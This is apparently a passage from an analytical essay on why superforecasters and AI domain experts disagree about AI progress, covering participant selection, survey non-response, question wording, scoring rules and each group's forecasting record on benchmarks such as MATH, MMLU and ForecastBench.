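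One concerned participant said the two groups had different starting points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. If an AI catastrophe requires all five, its probability is about 3%. If avoiding catastrophe requires all five, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of every step and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome they think requires all the steps. The sceptics tended to think catastrophe required many steps, while the concerned participants tended to think survival did.

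The same could happen with forecasts of growth. Someone who thinks explosive growth requires capable AI, cheap deployment, willing regulators and fast construction will multiply several probabilities and get a small number. Someone who expects capable AI to produce explosive growth unless something stops it will look for obstacles and may find none convincing.

Each side also trusted its own people. The median concerned participant's probability would fall from 25% to 6% if prominent researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, halved their estimates. The median sceptic's would not change. The sceptics would be influenced most by superforecasters becoming more worried. If they had thought the specialists simply knew something they did not, they should have expected a change in the specialists' views to affect their own. One sceptic said that these researchers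 "seem to think very differently to me" and that whether he followed them would depend on their reasons.

People can also interpret the same event in opposite ways. Ten of the 22 participants thought that world economic growth above 15% would be a sign of greater danger from AI, eight thought it would be a sign of less danger, and four thought it would make no difference. Both sides had members in each of the first two groups. Some argued that such growth would show how powerful AI had become, and others that it would show that people could control powerful AI.

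But both explanations could be partly true. The sceptics generally distrusted theory and said they would respond to demonstrations. Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's impact by more than experts did, as one would expect if they had been waiting for evidence, or if they had been behind on the facts and were catching up. Accuracy on short-range questions does not clearly favour the knowledge explanation either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

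### How much the 2023 study can settle

Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their disagreement, which limits what we can conclude from their lack of movement. In the 2022 tournament, the sceptics had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. That was not unusual for a superforecaster, since the tournament's median was 0.38%. But the eleven sceptics began the new study at a median of 0.10%, even though its question covered more outcomes than extinction. They had also already been through four months of debate, so anyone easily persuaded had probably left the pool. For the other group, the researchers looked for people likely to give at least 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. By comparison, the median AI expert in the tournament had put extinction at 3%.

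The study therefore compared two camps whose estimates differed about 250-fold, whereas those of the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts had differed about eightfold. It shows that information alone does not easily change settled views. Ordinary superforecasters, who were initially less sceptical, might have changed their estimates more.

The camps also did not divide neatly by technical knowledge. Two of the sceptics were domain experts, and several of the concerned participants had strong public records as forecasters. A better test of the knowledge explanation would be to recruit superforecasters regardless of their views, give a random half of them regular use of the newest AI systems for several months, and compare the two halves' forecasts.

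## Whether the choice of participants creates the gap

Superforecasters can look cautious or bold depending on which experts researchers compare them with. Karger and colleagues asked how fast the American economy would grow in the late 2040s if AI progressed rapidly. The median superforecaster said 4.0% a year, which was lower than the 5.3% expected by specialists from AI companies and think tanks but higher than the 3.5% expected by economists.

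### Who chooses to work on AI

People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, to take a job at a company that builds it, and to spend several hours answering questions about it. Their jobs may then strengthen the belief. An employee of an AI company may own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, and works among colleagues who expect it. A policy researcher whose job is funded by donors worried about powerful AI faces similar pressure. Academics can face the opposite pressure, since they may lose the respect of colleagues if they predict an upheaval that never comes.

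The choice of experts mattered most in the acceleration pilot, which had only eight. METR invited people who had done technical research in AI or forecast its progress. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant subject, and three more had done machine learning research. All eight had some experience forecasting AI trends, which few people take up unless they expect AI to matter. METR warns that the eight do not represent AI specialists in general.

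In a group that small, one invitation can change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the eight experts had put the chance of a threefold speed-up at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 30%, 50% and 60%. Their median would be 20%, the figure the pilot reported. If the organisers had replaced the person who said 60% with another who said 5%, the median would have been 12.5%. The gap with the superforecasters, whose median was 8%, would have shrunk from 12 percentage points to 4.5.

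The 2022 tournament probably had a stronger selection effect, because many of its experts studied threats to human survival. In the follow-up survey, the AI specialists' median for extreme growth by 2100 was half that of the experts as a whole, so the experts on other subjects must have raised the overall figure. Some of them may have chosen their work because they already believed the world could change drastically. If so, the gap should shrink when researchers recruit more widely. It was much smaller in the 2025 expert panel, but by then both groups had also seen three more years of AI progress.

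### Who answers the surveys

Most experts whom researchers approach do not take part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 for the economic effects study, and 147 finished the survey. They kept the 121 who met their criteria: 69 economists, 27 AI company staff and 25 policy researchers. Superforecasters were far more willing to take part. In the table, the panel's expert figures give the size of the pool from which Murphy and colleagues recruited.

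| Study | Group | Approached or in the pool | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI policy researchers | 881 | 96 | 11% |
| Expert panel | Economists | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Expert panel | Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Expert panel | AI industry staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Expert panel | Superforecasters | 67 | 60 | 90% |
| Economic effects study | All experts | 4,866 | 147 | 3% |
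| Economic effects study | Superforecasters | 54 | 38 | 70% |

The panel's expert rows add up to 280, not 339, probably because they leave out people whom other participants recommended. Murphy and colleagues invited 172 people on such recommendations. This may have added to the selection effect, since people tend to recommend colleagues who share their interests.

Both studies take a lot of time, so an expert who thinks AI is a passing fad has little reason to join either. The economic effects survey took eight hours on average, with experts earning $100 an hour and superforecasters $60. Panel members receive a survey about once a month for at least three years.

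When so few people answer, a modest difference in willingness to respond can distort the result. Suppose one economist in five expects AI to transform the economy, and 6% of them answer a survey while only 2% of the others do. Out of 1,000 invitations, the survey would get 12 answers from economists who expect a transformation and 16 from the rest. The first group would make up 43% of the sample, although it is only 20% of economists. The overall response rate would be 2.8%, close to the real one.

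The superforecasters' results are much less exposed to this problem. Sixteen of the 54 did not take part in the economic effects study. Even if all sixteen would have given higher forecasts than everyone who did, the median of the full 54 would still lie between the 27th and 28th lowest of the 38 answers collected. But the researchers found the 54 through existing connections, so they had already chosen people who were likely to take part. Superforecasters who avoid such studies might think differently.

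Non-response has also affected earlier surveys of AI researchers. According to Murphy and colleagues, specialists in AI theory were more likely than others to answer a 2014 survey and were more worried about AI's harms. People who answered a 2018 survey had spent less time in the field than those who did not, and newer researchers expected AI to match people sooner.

### Correcting for who answered

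Researchers can partly correct for this by giving some answers more weight than others. Murphy and colleagues looked for ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and in which many people worry about AI. Counting anyone who worked on AI safety, 14% of the people they invited had such ties, compared with 28% of those who answered. To make the respondents match the invited group, the researchers counted each person with these ties roughly half as much.

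The experts' forecasts were also adjusted for several other characteristics, including age, experience and employer. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered, so their answers were given more weight. The corrections made little difference. On the typical question the experts' median did not change, and the largest shift in the first three waves was 0.38 standard deviations of the forecasts.

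This is fairly good evidence that the panel's results do not depend on the characteristics the researchers recorded. But weighting cannot correct for characteristics they did not record. If two economists have the same age, experience and nationality, and only the one excited about AI answers, weighting will treat that answer as typical of both.

Karger and colleagues adjusted only their results for economists, because the other groups were too small. Of the economists who took part, 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of those in the pool. Karger and colleagues say their results for AI company staff and policy researchers describe the participants, not their professions as a whole.

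### Whether company staff expect faster progress

If money or company culture made people expect rapid progress, the panel's industry staff should forecast faster change than its academics and policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues found little sign of this. The forecasts of the four kinds of expert differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons.

Of those 408 comparisons, 204 compared industry staff with another kind of expert. Even if all 32 significant differences were among these, industry staff would have differed from the others in 16% of cases, about half as often as superforecasters differed from experts as a whole. The true figure is probably lower, since chance alone would produce some differences between the other three kinds of expert.

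These comparisons could have missed a small effect. By a rough calculation, two groups of about 70 people differ significantly only if, when one person is picked at random from each, the person from the same group gives the higher forecast at least about 60% of the time. On driverless cars, the expert gave the higher forecast in about 68% of such pairs of experts and superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues would very probably have found a difference that large between industry staff and economists. But they could easily have missed one as small as the gap across all the forecasts, where the expert expected faster progress than the superforecaster in only about 55% of pairs.

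The industry group also included many people without a direct stake in the leading laboratories. Of its 76 members, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and another 21 had worked on leading models or were employed by other prominent AI companies. The comparison covered only the first three waves, and the Forecasting Research Institute did not ask about the research feedback loop until the fourth. Company staff might hold more distinctive views about the feedback loop than about driverless cars or drug sales.

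The heads of the companies do expect much faster change than the panel. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". In August 2025, Elon Musk agreed with a social media user who predicted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The panel's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in America to grow 2% by then.

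Company heads have a financial reason to talk about rapid progress, but people who already believed in it are also more likely to have founded AI companies. Their employees may agree with them more than the surveys show. Staff at the top laboratories answered the panel's invitation less often than other experts, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people who expect the fastest progress. If so, the sample understates how fast experts expect progress to be, and the real gap with superforecasters is wider than the measured one.

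### What a forecasting record selects for

Superforecasters were also selected, and the process may have favoured people who expect little change. They earned the title mainly on geopolitical questions that closed within months, a period in which most governments stay in power and most borders don't move.

Suppose an upheaval has a 5% chance of happening in any one season. In 19 seasons out of 20, a forecaster who always gives it 0% will score better on that question than one who correctly gives it 5%. A single season therefore cannot show who judges rare upheavals well, and it slightly favours people who ignore them. The effect is small on any one question, and superforecasters had to do well on more than a hundred. But a habit of ignoring rare upheavals would matter when forecasting an event like explosive growth.

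Murphy and colleagues split 832 of the panel's members of the public into a more accurate group and a less accurate group of equal size, based on their answers to 24 earlier questions about events less than six months away, such as Meta's share price at the end of May 2025. They then compared the groups' forecasts about AI to see whether the more accurate people expected slower progress. In half of the 68 forecasts, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The more accurate group expected less progress in 28% of the forecasts and more progress in 22%.

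That is nearly even, so being good at short-range questions does not seem to go with expecting slow change from AI. But this is a weak test of whether the same holds for superforecasters, because scoring in the better half on 24 questions is much easier than finishing in the top 2% over a whole season. A habit of expecting little change might appear only among the very best forecasters.

### Age and habit

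At least 40% of the superforecasters in the economic effects study were 55 or older. Among the AI company staff and policy researchers, no one of known age was 55 or older. About 95% of the superforecasters were men, compared with about 70% of the AI specialists and 83% of the economists.

Older people have seen more technologies fall short of their promise, and retired people have less reason to use the newest AI tools every day. Either could lead them to expect slower change. Karger and colleagues do not report superforecasters' answers by age, but they did correct the economists' answers by giving more weight to experienced economists and to North Americans. This slightly lowered the group's growth forecasts and moved its forecasts of the labour-force participation rate further from today's level. Experienced economists may therefore expect less growth but more disruption to work, although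 the correction does not separate the effect of experience from that of nationality.

The effect of the sex ratio is harder to assess. At most two of the 38 superforecasters were women, too few to compare with the men, and it is not obvious which way an excess of men would shift the forecasts.

The public's forecasts also count against age and sex as the main cause, since the public too expected slower change than the AI experts. Murphy and colleagues weighted the public's answers to match the American population, which is younger than the superforecasters and about half female. With those weights, the public's median forecast was that generative AI would assist 10% of American working hours in 2030, compared with 18% for the experts. In separate tests on the unweighted answers, the public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, while superforecasters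 did so in 26%.

Superforecasters might also share a preference for moderate forecasts. In the economic effects study, the middle half of them put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 between 5% and 15%, a narrower range than in any other group. People who have learned from the same tournaments and discussed questions in the same teams could easily settle on similar answers. But superforecasters do not always give moderate forecasts. They gave a higher forecast than experts for drugs discovered by AI, and assuming rapid AI progress, they gave growth above 10% a higher probability than economists did. In the acceleration pilot, their median chance of a threefold speed-up rose from 8% to 18% when they were told to assume that AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects.

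Age and temperament also hardly change in nine months, yet the gap between superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of AI's impact had halved when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people again in 2026. Such traits are therefore unlikely to explain the half that closed, though they might explain the rest.

### Telling selection from knowledge

Selection does not necessarily bias the experts' forecasts. Someone who joined an AI laboratory in 2020 because they expected language models to improve quickly held that view before they had a salary to protect, and they turned out to be right. Laboratory staff also see new systems before the public does. If the best evidence persuades people that AI is moving fast, some of them will go to work on it, and a survey will find that insiders expect faster progress. A survey would find the same thing if the insiders were simply enthusiasts,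 so this result alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

The direction in which people change their minds can help distinguish the two explanations. Superforecasters have moved towards the experts' view since 2025, as we would expect if the experts had known something that later became obvious. But this could also happen if both groups were caught up in the same public excitement, so the forecasts will have to be checked against events.

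Comparing kinds of expert, as Murphy and colleagues did, can show whether employment matters, but not much about the effect of interest in AI, because nearly all the panel's experts chose to work on the subject. A better test would compare AI specialists with people who have the same training but work on something else, such as computer scientists who design databases. The economic effects study allows a rough version of this, since it recruited 24 of its economists for their work on AI and 43 for their work on growth and technology in general. If the two groups gave similar forecasts, interest in AI would be a poor explanation for experts' faster forecasts. If they differed, researchers would still have to find out whether the AI economists knew more or were only more enthusiastic, for example by testing both groups on what current systems can do.

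Researchers could also match each superforecaster with an expert of similar age, sex and nationality and see how much of the gap remains. The economic effects study lacks the participants for this, because at least 15 of its superforecasters are older than any of its AI company staff whose age is known. The expert panel would be a better source of matches, since more than half of its computer scientists are professors. To test the effect of non-response, researchers could pay a random sample of the experts who ignored the invitation much more to answer a few of the same questions. If their forecasts were closer to the superforecasters' than to those of the experts who volunteered, selection would account for part of the gap.

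## Whether the two groups answer the same question

Two people who agree about the future can still give different forecasts if they understand a question differently. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helped write the paper on the expert panel, warns in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a poorly defined question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". Some of the gap between superforecasters and experts may come from reading the wording of the questions differently.

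Awkward wording affects the gap between superforecasters and experts only when the two groups read the same words differently. If it lowers everyone's forecasts equally, the gap stays the same.

### What "three times as fast" means

The acceleration pilot asked about growth in effective compute between an older AI model and a newer one. This growth is the factor by which developers would have had to increase the older model's computing power to match the newer model's performance, using only the algorithms of the older model's time and about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice as much computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

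METR asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. METR called this a threefold acceleration because six years of progress would fit into two.

Suppose that effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024, or a millionfold over the six years. A threefold acceleration would fit that growth into two years, so effective compute would have to grow a thousandfold each year. Whatever the usual yearly factor is, a threefold acceleration means cubing it. Someone who hears "three times as fast" might instead imagine thirtyfold growth a year, which would come to only 900-fold over the two years.

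The two years also had to end before 2029, so they had to begin by the start of 2027. If effective compute grew only tenfold in 2027, it would have to grow 100,000-fold in 2028.

Both groups thought that physical computing power was unlikely to grow much faster than before, so most of the acceleration would have to come from better algorithms. If the tenfold yearly growth consists of four times as much computing power and algorithms that are 2.5 times as efficient, and computing power keeps growing fourfold, then thousandfold yearly growth would require algorithms to become 250 times as efficient each year. That is about six times the usual pace, because 2.5 to the sixth power is about 244.

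The definition also relies on an imagined comparison. No single test can fairly compare models a millionfold apart in effective compute. Earlier researchers often measured how well a model predicts text, but that misses the gains from later stages of training, which produced the reasoning models. METR therefore told participants to imagine a panel of experts judging the models' relative economic value, so each forecaster had to guess what such a panel would conclude.

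### What the pilot's participants took it to mean

From the participants' written reasons, METR found that experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI. Superforecasters were split on whether it did.

The experts' background may explain their reading, because specialists in forecasting AI trends often measure the distance to AGI in effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and converted expected progress in algorithms into extra computing power. Tom Davidson later modelled how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from doing 20% of AI research tasks to doing all of them. Someone who knows these models will probably see a millionfold increase in effective compute in two years as a large part of the way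 to AGI, while someone new to the term might see only a big gain in efficiency.

This difference can't easily explain why experts gave the acceleration a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. The experts read the question as requiring AGI, which makes the event harder to bring about, so their probability should have been lower than the superforecasters', other things being equal.

The readings matter more for the questions about what an acceleration would do to society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in a single year. An expert who assumed AGI would have pictured a much stranger world than a superforecaster who assumed better software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both see a 40% chance of such a change in energy use with AGI and almost no chance without it. The expert answers 40%, while a superforecaster who thinks there is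 a 50% chance that the acceleration involves AGI answers about 20%.

The actual gap was far larger than that. Superforecasters' medians for the four events were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%, and assuming a threefold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar proportions. The gap remained when METR asked participants to assume a tenfold acceleration. At the illustrative rate, that means growth by a factor of ten billion a year, which few people could mistake for an ordinary improvement in software. In explaining their forecasts, the superforecasters also doubted that AGI itself would have such effects, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene.

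Superforecasters' and domain experts' forecasts were closest when METR described what AI had done. Their median probabilities of an acceleration were within three points when they assumed that AI did better than human researchers on month-long projects. When they assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the domain experts thought an acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. A superforecaster who distrusts such panels may not take their agreement as proof that AI can do the work. The sceptics in the 2023 study would probably have reacted similarly, since they would not have changed their forecasts if prominent alignment researchers had halved theirs.

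### Reading the fine print

Mayland says he looks for details that are "almost legalistic". The expert panel had to forecast when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. He checked the rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, and found that it waits at least two years after publication before accepting a solution. For the answer to be yes by the end of 2027, someone had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland gave this a 2% chance. The median expert gave it 10%, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's report on AI in science. So many experts probably overlooked the rule or didn't apply it.

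Careful reading of this kind tends to lower a forecast, because every extra condition makes an event less likely. If superforecasters notice more conditions than experts do, they will expect milestones later even if they are equally optimistic about AI. But on this question the two groups' median forecasts for 2030 were almost identical, at 20.5% for superforecasters and 20.4% for experts. Mayland's own forecast was 40%, mainly because the head of Google DeepMind had said his company was close to solving one of the problems.

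Mayland read the question about driverless cars just as carefully, checking whether the engineering body that defines levels of automation might change its definitions and whether other companies would publish their trip numbers as openly as Waymo does. He forecast that driverless cars would make 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, against the experts' median of 7.3%. He attributed the difference to regulations and physical obstacles that slow companies as they expand from city to city. For 2030 he forecast 17.3%, close to the experts' 20% and more than twice the superforecasters' median. He is only one forecaster, but his close reading did not lead to consistently slow forecasts.

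The panel's written reasons show that people read the same words differently. LEAP reports that those who gave the Millennium Prize question a high probability tended to count any real speed-up as substantial assistance, while those who gave a low one required a contribution that mathematicians could not have made without AI. Some who gave low forecasts for the share of drug sales from "AI-discovered" drugs doubted that older statistical methods would count as AI. Researchers judge whether a scientific paper is "AI-engaged" from its abstract, and some forecasters expected a low share of such papers because AI would become too common to mention, so a low forecast there is compatible with believing that AI will change all of science.

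LEAP compares the reasons of high and low forecasters, not those of experts and superforecasters, so it does not show whether superforecasters read the questions more narrowly. If anything, their answers to the drug question suggest that they read it more broadly. Their forecast for 2040 was almost double the experts', as one would expect if they had counted any drug that AI helped to find.

### Tasks and occupations

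The wording of a question can shift forecast dates by decades. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. It conducted its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the results. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, and its analysis covers 1,580 of those who answered.

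The researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In 2016 the estimate was 2061. When the same survey asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 56 years later. The survey paper suggests that differences in definitions and question format explain part of the gap, but the full cause is uncertain. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations picture a whole nurse or judge, while people asked about tasks picture the parts of the job that a machine could do most easily.

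The 56-year difference is four times the gap between superforecasters' and experts' 2022 dates for advanced AI. But the researchers answered differently worded questions, while the two groups in the tournament answered the same one. Different readings of that question could explain the tournament's gap only if superforecasters thought mostly of occupations and experts mostly of tasks. Nobody seems to have tested this. The closest evidence is the panel's 2026 question about AGI, which was explicitly about occupations, and superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts did.

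Some questions are much less sensitive to wording. The AI Impacts survey used three versions of a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio, the mean answer was 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% across all three. Either the changes of wording made little difference or their effects cancelled out.

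### Percentages and very small chances

People's answers also depend on how they have to write a probability. In an experiment connected with the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%, or one in 20. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the chances of rare events such as being struck by lightning, and their median was one in 15 million. Because the second group got both a different format and the examples, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

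A person who thinks something is extremely unlikely may type 1% or 5% because those seem like small numbers. If the tournament's experts did this more often than its superforecasters, the percentage format would have widened the gap on rare events such as human extinction caused by AI, which the median superforecaster put at 0.38% and the median AI expert at 3%. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but their records do not show that they handle tiny ones well, because the simple Brier score barely penalizes such small errors. Someone who believes an event has a 0.1% chance and reports 1% worsens their expected score by less than 0.0001.

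Rounding of this kind has little effect on larger probabilities. It would not turn a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 into 45.5%, and it does not directly affect forecasts of dates.

### The panel's scenarios for 2030

The expert panel's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a three-minute song that listeners would judge as good as one from a major record label. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though slowly and with occasional human help. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until 2032, although that is a stricter test than the one in the slow scenario.

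Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described had no lower scenario to choose. The label "slow" may also have led others to treat that scenario as the minimum. One of the panel's researchers replied that participants were forecasting which scenario would match best, so the slow one also covered anything slower. The researcher also said that some participants thought the slow scenario had already happened. If so, people disagreed about what AI could do in 2025 as well as what it would do by 2030, and each answer reflected both judgments.

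The second criticism was about the experts' 23% figure for rapid progress. The institute at first reported it as a probability, but the question was what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

The expected share of votes can differ substantially from the probability. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to vote that it happened if it did, and 20% if it didn't. She should then expect an average vote share of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34%. This is also her best answer, because the institute scores by squared error. If the institute reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress, it would overstate her belief by 14 percentage points.

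The institute corrected its paper, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the rapid scenario fits best. Its researchers defended the question's design, saying that people may disagree by 2030 about which scenario came true and that a panel vote would give them a result to score forecasts against. Even with the correction, it is unclear how participants understood the question, and at least one superforecaster said he had answered as if it asked for a probability.

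These problems affected both experts and superforecasters, and could have hidden a gap as easily as created one. In the example, someone who answers the question as written gives rapid progress 34%, while someone who answers with a plain probability gives it 20%. If superforecasters followed the wording more closely than experts did, their answers for rapid progress would be inflated relative to the experts'.

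### Questions that leave little to interpret

Superforecasters and experts also differed on questions with much simpler wording. The panel forecast the share of American electricity that AI systems will use, which depends more on measurement than on anyone's idea of AGI. The median superforecaster expected 3% in 2027, 6% in 2030 and 10% in 2040, while the median expert expected 4%, 7% and 12%. The gap is small, but the superforecasters' median was lower for all three years, as usual.

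The 2022 tournament asked about two components of effective compute separately, without mentioning AGI. Hadshar's companion post, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, gives each group's range for yearly growth in spending on computing and in the efficiency of algorithms. Multiplying these ranges, without counting any fall in chip prices, gives growth of about 1.3 to 1.8 times a year for superforecasters and 1.5 to 2.0 times for experts. This estimate is rough because the efficiency figures come from a question about image recognition, but superforecasters expected slower growth even when they forecast the components one at a time.

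The groups were also far apart on whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year, a question defined purely by a number. In 2022, the experts' median was about seven times the superforecasters'. The two camps in the 2023 study were even further apart, although they had spent eight weeks explaining their positions to one another, which gave them plenty of time to notice if they meant different things. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap on economic growth. It probably matters more for questions about AGI and what an acceleration would imply, where people have to decide for themselves what the words mean.

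Two groups can also give the same forecast to a plainly worded question and still disagree. In the panel's fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found deep disagreements in the written reasons behind similar numbers. Some forecasters thought a financial bubble was driving data centre construction and the high value of AI companies. Others expected AI agents to bring those companies far more revenue without more staff. A forecaster who expects a bubble and one who expects AI to transform the economy could both have forecast about 90 gigawatts of data centre capacity for 2030, close to both groups' medians.

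## Which group has forecast AI better so far

Domain experts did better than superforecasters on the AI questions from the 2022 tournament that can now be checked, although both groups underestimated progress. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and superforecasters have been closer on some newer AI questions.

### The AI questions from 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The 172 apparently counts each part of the tournament's 59 topics separately. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to the actual results. Three of the AI questions were about the best AI score on a standard test: MATH (school competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another was about when an AI would win a gold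 medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

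The experts gave each of the four results a higher probability than the superforecasters did, by a factor ranging from about 2.2 for QuALITY to 3.7 for the olympiad. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models lifted all four, so it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence, which favours the experts by about 3 to 1. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give the experts' view a 75% chance.

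*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the same pattern in forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the superforecasters were furthest off. Steinhardt found these superforecasters through Hypermind, a forecasting company, so they may not have earned the title in the ACE tournament. The best-calibrated forecasts, meaning those whose probabilities best matched what happened, came from Metaculus users and from Steinhardt, who works on machine learning.

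### Hydrogen, carbon capture and overall accuracy

The superforecasters' caution made their forecasts more accurate for technologies that improved slowly. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

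Superforecasters therefore expected less progress than experts in both AI and climate technology. A general habit of discounting promises about new technology would produce this pattern, and would make forecasts more or less accurate depending on the technology. Even so, both groups were far too optimistic about carbon dioxide capture, by factors of 32 and 60. We also can't say that specialists always exaggerate progress in their own field, because the AI results showed the opposite.

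Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Well-educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between the tournament groups.

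Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so forecasters could score well by expecting little change. The results on the four AI questions are therefore better evidence of which group forecasts AI better than the overall tie is, though four questions is a very small sample.

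### Newer forecasts of AI capability

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%, so the 2026 result will be at least that high.

The jump looks less dramatic as a count of problems. A reader commented under the institute's post that the set had 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. When the survey ran, the best models had solved one each, but together they had solved three. Each problem adds almost seven percentage points to the score. The institute's summary does not give the superforecasters' median for this question, so we can't tell which group was closer.

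Both groups' spring 2026 forecasts for METR's measure of task length also look too low. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that by 8 May one model had nearly reached the two groups' median forecasts for the end of the year.

Superforecasters were closer than experts in predicting when AI would beat them at forecasting. Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems' forecasts with people's. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes the panel's fifth wave, in which participants predicted when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. By July 2026 the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that one AI system ranked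 above the superforecasters on questions taken from forecasting markets. If that is right, all three groups' predicted dates were too late, and the superforecasters' was the closest.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. AI systems now answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare the two. Good Judgment also cites the institute's earlier finding that one model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it had been given, so the model may have been copying them.

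Some superforecasters had expected an early AI win partly because of how the test worked. They noted that many of the questions were about weather, sport and financial data, and that developers could enter many systems until one did well by luck. Superforecasters' close reading of questions can evidently lead them to forecast earlier dates as well as later ones.

### People who expected very fast progress

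A survey by the website AI Digest, whose results Epoch AI reviewed, shows how well 421 enthusiasts forecast events in 2025. Nearly three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey did not compare them with superforecasters, but it tests the view that the superforecasters doubted.

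| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
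| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

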